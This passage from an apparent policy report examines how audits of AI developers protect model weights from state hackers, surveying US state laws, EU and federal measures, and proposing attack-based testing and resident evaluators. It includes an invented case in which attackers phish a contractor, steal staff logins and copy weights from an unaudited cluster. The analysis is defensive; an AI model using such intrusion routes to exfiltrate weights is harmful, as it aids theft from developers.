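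Developers also have less room for failure. A utility can lose a small site and keep the power on, but a developer loses the model if even one attempt to steal the weights succeeds. If a state has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A developer's defences would therefore have to be much better than a utility's to offer the same protection against lasting harm.

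## What the utility record predicts for security audits of AI developers

No American law yet requires an outside auditor to check how well an AI developer protects its model weights. Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits of large developers, starting in January 2028. Until then, the companies largely write their own security rules and either check their own compliance or hire someone to do it.

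The utilities' experience suggests that audits will close the easiest ways into an AI company but provide little assurance against a determined state.

### The rules in December 2026

| Arrangement | Who checks | Against what | Does anyone attack the system as a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company; the state Attorney General can sue | The company's own published framework | No requirement |
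| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company; a new state office receives reports | The company's own published framework | No requirement |
| Illinois' AI Safety Measures Act, audits from January 2028 | An independent auditor, every year | The law and the company's framework | The duty is a compliance audit |
| EU code of practice | The company; the European Commission can enforce the underlying law | A security goal that the company sets | Red-teaming is among the suggested measures |
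| US federal testing framework | Federal agencies | Classified tests of a model's hacking ability | The tests examine the model, not the company's defences |
| White House accord | An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | The company's own controls | No known term |
| SOC 2 | An accounting firm | General security criteria | No requirement, but many companies commission one |
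| ISO 27001 | A certification body | An international standard for managing security | No requirement, but many companies commission one |

#### State laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. The framework must describe how the company stops insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring "unreleased model weights" without permission. These presumably include the weights of a model that customers can use online but cannot download.

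The law sets no minimum strength for these protections. The company must also describe its approach to using third parties to assess risks, but it doesn't have to let anyone inspect its security. A utility, by contrast, must meet the CIP requirements whether or not it would have chosen them.

In California, a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can bring the case. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Utilities face a higher maximum of almost $1.6 million per violation per day. Penalising companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise little. The law forbids materially false statements about compliance, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

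New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) has almost the same clause on weights but calls for companies to describe their practices "in detail". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for each later one.

New York may still become the stricter state, because the law gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the department has led in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. The department already requires many financial companies to have someone try to break into their systems at least once a year, and it could try to introduce a similar requirement for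 AI developers.

Both states' reporting rules have a large gap. Developers must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, only if it results in death or bodily injury. A spy who quietly copied a model would probably not trigger that duty. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have made such a theft reportable if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. In California, late amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a State Assembly committee analysis.

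As the laws stand, this gap will also weaken the public statistics, which will probably leave out the thefts that matter most to a study of state espionage. California's emergency services office must publish anonymous totals of reported incidents every year from 2027, and New York's new office must do so from 2028. Regulators have never published comparable figures on breaches at audited utilities, so totals that included these thefts could have been a real advance.

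Employees may fill part of the gap. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of serious incidents if they tell the Attorney General that their company has broken the law, including by breaking its own framework. For this purpose, the law defines an incident more broadly, to include a theft of weights that causes loss of property. But legislators removed contractors from the protection, according to the Assembly's analysis, and contractors are often well placed to see how a client's security works in practice.

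In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to make them hire an independent auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found no equivalent duty in the California or New York laws.

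The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) says each company must write a framework that covers cybersecurity, among other subjects. It also mentions rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results. Publication would improve on FERC's audits, which are not public. But an annual compliance audit will largely measure a company against its own promises, so a company that promises little could pass easily.

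#### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to manage serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to do it. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that companies can demonstrate compliance by other means and that the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

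ASIS International reported that signatories must provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity" for their models and buildings, to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft. The level required depends on the company's "Security Goal", which states the kinds of attackers the company intends to keep out. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists protecting unreleased parameters and defending against insiders among the resulting measures.

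The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has two advantages over the American state laws. It requires a company to name the attackers it expects, which gives a reviewer something to test the defences against. It also commits signatories to recognising that they will often need at least "the state of the art", a standard that can become stricter without anyone rewriting the code. Its suggested security checks include outside reviews and red-teaming, but the company normally arranges these itself. Experts could also disagree about what the state of the art is.

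#### Federal measures

One aim of President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. But its main provision on advanced models concerns their ability to hack. Federal agencies were to develop classified tests of that ability, and the director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

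A model's score on such a test does not show how well its developer protects the weights. The order mentions cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements, but they apply to the government's access to the model. It expressly creates no licensing requirement.

The framework that followed may contain more, but the administration reportedly finalised it in early August without publishing it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). The same paper calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had seen it. If it includes terms on developers' own security, outsiders cannot judge them.

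On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a second order, which told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The same day, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

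The controls cover what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems. None of the reported terms covers the security of model weights. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as formalising self-regulation and noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

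#### Commercial certificates

Technology companies commonly use SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates to reassure business customers. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The more demanding version covers how the controls worked over several months. ISO 27001 covers how a company manages security as a whole, including how it identifies risks and chooses controls for them.

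Both can expose neglect, such as accounts left open after staff leave. But the company largely decides which systems are in scope, and a customer who sees only the certificate may not realise that the research cluster was left out. For utilities, by contrast, NERC sets the thresholds that determine which systems the full requirements cover.

### Five predictions

These predictions apply to large AI developers that undergo regular outside security audits. They run to the end of 2032, five years after the Illinois duty begins. The percentages are based on judgement rather than calculation.

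| Prediction | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| State hackers will usually enter through systems outside the audited boundary | 85% | In at least half of the documented break-ins, they start in an audited system |
| A clean audit will be weak evidence that a company can resist hackers with zero-days | 80% | Audit results reliably predict which companies withstand skilled testers who use unpublished flaws |
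| Mandatory controls will usually arrive at least two years after the methods they address become public | 70% | Regulators repeatedly make new controls binding within a year |
| Outsiders will be the first to notice at least a third of the known state intrusions | 65% | Developers' own staff find more than two-thirds |
| Audits will reduce the number of easy ways in | 85% | Testers find as many missing login protections and old, unpatched flaws after several years of audits as before |

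The prediction about entry has the most supporting cases. The Russian group used a construction company to reach Wolf Creek's business network, and the Littleton network was probably not subject to the full requirements. But the prediction would probably come true even if audits were useless, because most of a company's computers lie outside any boundary drawn around its weights. The prediction also does not address whether the hackers would get from those computers to the weights. No public case shows either group crossing from an office network into a covered system at a utility.

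Zero-days are a harder case because the utility record contains no known attack on an audited system that complied with the rules. The prediction therefore depends on the controls, most of which either assume that a fix is available or limit what an intruder can do after entry. A FERC audit checks whether the company carries out these controls but does not measure how they would perform against an unknown flaw.

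One good reason to doubt this prediction is that a physical limit on how much data can leave a building works regardless of which flaw the hackers used. An auditor who inspected the limit could learn something useful about how the company would hold up against even a very capable attacker. Audits could therefore be more informative if they relied less on passwords, patches and written procedures.

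The first deadline under the grid's internal monitoring rule will come more than five years after FERC's order, but AI rules may move faster. SB 53 requires companies to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish material changes within 30 days, so a developer can respond to a new attack without waiting for a regulator. It can also weaken its framework just as quickly if it publishes a justification. Illinois allowed about 18 months between signing its law and requiring the first audits, which doesn't include the time needed to discover problems with the audits themselves.

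There is less evidence about who finds intruders. The FBI warned Littleton, Microsoft caught Volt Typhoon stealing data in Guam, and an outside tip alerted Anthropic to contractors' unauthorised use of its models. Outsiders probably play a smaller role than these cases suggest, because a company that catches its own intruder can often keep quiet, while a government agency may publicise its success. Leading developers also have much larger security teams than a small-town utility, so the prediction is for a third of known cases rather than most.

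Audits should work best against simple methods like those the Russian group used in 2017, because an auditor can easily check for limits on outgoing connections and for multi-factor login. But the benefit may be small if rich AI companies already have these protections.

A lack of reported thefts will not settle any of these predictions, because a spy's success may take a long time to become public. Tests in which specialists attack a company could provide evidence much sooner.

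### An invented developer that passes its audit

Suppose a developer called Alder keeps the master copy of its best model in a storage cluster. Two people must approve any access, the cluster can send out only small amounts of data, and Alder keeps complete records of who has used it. An independent auditor spends a month examining the cluster and finds no problems.

Alder also pays a small contractor to help measure how well new models perform. For this work, a research team keeps another copy of the weights on an evaluation cluster. The team considers this copy temporary and has never mentioned it to the people who set the audit's scope.

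State hackers break into the contractor, much as the Russian group broke into the construction company in Michigan. They use the contractor's emails, which look familiar to Alder's staff, to obtain several employees' login details. They then learn about the evaluation cluster from internal documents on the office network. One of the stolen accounts belongs to a researcher with access to the cluster, and the hackers use it to copy the weights from there.

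They never touch the storage cluster, and every sentence in the auditor's report is still true.

| Place | Who was responsible for it | What the auditor examined |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor's network | The contractor, under its agreement with Alder | Nothing |
| Staff accounts | Alder's IT department | Only those with access to the storage cluster |
| The evaluation cluster | The research team | Nothing |
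| The storage cluster | Alder's security team | All of it |

Each group may have done its own job reasonably well, but nobody was responsible for tracking every copy of the weights, and the auditor accepted a boundary Alder had drawn. Utilities that left small generators out of their ratings made a similar mistake.

A good audit can reduce the overall risk only modestly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that before the audit, hackers had a 10% chance of stealing the weights from the storage cluster and a 20% chance of stealing them from the evaluation cluster. If they tried both and the chances were independent, they would succeed 28% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). If the audit leads Alder to cut the risk at the storage cluster from 10% to 1%, the overall risk falls only to about 21% (1 − 0.99 × 0.8).

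Under California's law, Alder's liability would depend on the wording of its framework. If the framework promised protections for every copy of its unreleased weights, Alder probably broke that promise. If it described only the storage cluster, Alder may have complied. Either way, the theft of the weights would be a ground for mandatory reporting in California or New York only if it led to a death or injury. A security engineer who knew that Alder was breaking its framework could tell the Attorney General and would be legally protected from retaliation. The contractor's staff would not have that protection under SB 53.

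From 2028, the independent audit that Illinois requires could catch the problem if the auditor asked where all the copies were. An auditor who checked only the systems named in a narrow framework would probably miss it again.

### Drawing the boundary around the weights

The most direct remedy would be to audit every system that holds the weights and every account that can grant access to them. At Alder, the audit would then include the evaluation cluster and the researcher's account, but not necessarily the contractor's whole network.

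NERC's worry about spreading staff and money too thinly would apply to AI developers too. Researchers need to work with models, so a boundary that included every connected system could grow to cover most of the company. Ordinary work would then be slow and expensive, and managers would press for exceptions.

But a wider boundary would also give companies a reason to keep fewer copies. Alder could delete the copy on the evaluation cluster instead of paying to audit it, or let researchers use the model through an interface that doesn't reveal the weights. Utilities responded similarly to their 1,500-megawatt threshold by dividing networks so that no single system controlled that much generation.

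In that precedent, the divided systems usually escaped the full requirements. An AI developer might similarly split its weights among several systems and argue that none of them held a complete model. A sensible rule would count those systems as one.

Even a very wide audit boundary would mainly prevent a company from passing just because the auditor had looked in the wrong place, and would not show whether the defences worked.

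### Testing by attack

Banks already face tests that resemble a real attack more closely. The Bank of England introduced one such scheme, CBEST, in 2014. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires important financial firms that regulators select to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years.

In such a test, specialists first study which groups are likely to attack the bank and how they operate. A red team then imitates those groups against the bank's live systems for weeks or months. Only a few people at the bank know about the exercise, so it also shows whether the ordinary security staff notice the attack. Afterwards, the red team and the defenders review the attack together, and the bank has to fix the weaknesses. The test can include outside suppliers that support the bank's critical work.

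A similar test at Alder could have started with the contractor and asked the red team to reach any copy of the weights, so the evaluation cluster's absence from the auditor's list would not have mattered. The test could also have shown whether anyone noticed the stolen accounts, which a review of written procedures cannot do.

A successful red team test shows that at least one route is open, but a failed one is much harder to interpret. If each test had a 30% chance of finding a way to the weights, Alder would still pass three independent tests in a row about 34% of the time (0.7³), so a board would be seriously mistaken to treat three clean results as proof of safety.

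Testers also face limits that spies do not. They have a fixed budget and a deadline, and they cannot blackmail an employee or threaten someone's family. A foreign agency might spend years placing a person in the company. Testers may have no valuable zero-days, though the company can partly make up for this by giving them access to one device and asking how far they can get from there.

The tests also carry risks. A red team might interrupt a training run, and its report would show a real attacker how to get in, so the company would have to guard the report and limit how many people saw it. A regulator could publish anonymous results across several companies, such as how often the testers reached the model weights and how often staff detected them, without describing the routes they took.

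Companies would also be tempted to choose friendly testers or exclude awkward systems from tests. Regulators could reduce this problem by approving the scope and the testers, as financial authorities already do for many tests. In the United States, New York's Department of Financial Services seems well suited to this role, if its new powers extend that far.

Despite these limits, attack-based testing would be the most useful addition to an ordinary audit. It would show what happens when capable attackers try to enter systems that meet the rules, which is evidence we lack for utilities.

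### Warnings from government

Intelligence agencies and the FBI can sometimes detect an attack by watching the hackers' own servers. The FBI's warning let Littleton remove intruders that the utility had not found itself. A standing arrangement between the government and AI developers could make such warnings faster. Littleton's manager first suspected that the FBI's call was a scam, so the arrangement could also specify whom to call and how to prove that a call is genuine.

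Experts seem to favour sharing information of this kind. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. Between 70% and 91% agreed, depending on the type of risk, that incident reporting and sharing security information would be effective. Between 62% and 87% agreed that outside audits before a model's release would be. The ranges overlap, and the survey covered AI risks in general, so it does not show that warnings would prevent more thefts of weights than audits would.

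The June 2026 order may also help. It told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, in which companies take part voluntarily, to find software flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches. Volt Typhoon loses a potential zero-day if the clearinghouse finds the flaw first, though owners of the affected equipment would still have to install the fix.

The main weakness of warnings is that they can come too late. A warning after about nine months still helped Littleton because nobody had cut its power. An AI developer warned that late would probably be unable to protect its model. It also couldn't safely let officials watch the intruders for another month, as Littleton did, unless it was sure the intruders couldn't copy the weights.

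Governments might also hesitate to share what they know, because a warning could reveal how they were watching the hackers. A company that relied on the FBI to warn it would depend on the FBI's priorities, which might differ from its own.

### Evaluators inside companies

In November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would include placing evaluators inside leading AI companies (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long had a similar arrangement at American nuclear plants, where it stations resident inspectors who can watch ordinary work instead of arriving for a scheduled visit.

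An evaluator based at Alder might hear about the evaluation cluster in a meeting and ask who was protecting it, or notice when a team started making routine exceptions to a rule. An annual auditor may see only the tidy version staff prepared.

How well this worked would depend on which evaluators the company had to admit and what they were allowed to examine. An expert in testing models for dangerous behavior may know little about network security. Evaluators could also become too close to the people they were checking, especially if the company paid them or might offer them a job. Regulators could rotate evaluators between companies, but each would need time to learn the new company's systems.

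Audits also create a security risk, because an outsider with broad access to several AI companies would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. Evaluators should therefore be able to inspect how a company controls access to its weights without being allowed to copy the weights.

### Grading the audits

Another approach is to state how much confidence an audit deserves. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for outside checks of developers' safety and security claims. The lowest is a limited review over a fixed period, and the highest would be continuous verification designed to work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

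These levels would make it harder for a company to present a brief document review as a thorough investigation, and would give customers and regulators a way to ask for a more demanding audit. But the demanding levels would be expensive and would require access that companies may be reluctant to give. An auditor who continuously monitored a developer would hold some of its most sensitive information, and so would have to be very secure too.

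A high assurance level would also not mean that a company had strong defences. An auditor could be almost certain that Alder's storage cluster could resist criminals but not a state. RAND's security levels rate the strength of the defences, while Brundage and colleagues' levels rate how well someone has checked a claim about them. A useful certificate would give both levels, the systems the auditor examined and the date. Alder's customers could then have seen that the certificate covered one cluster and asked where else the company kept its weights.
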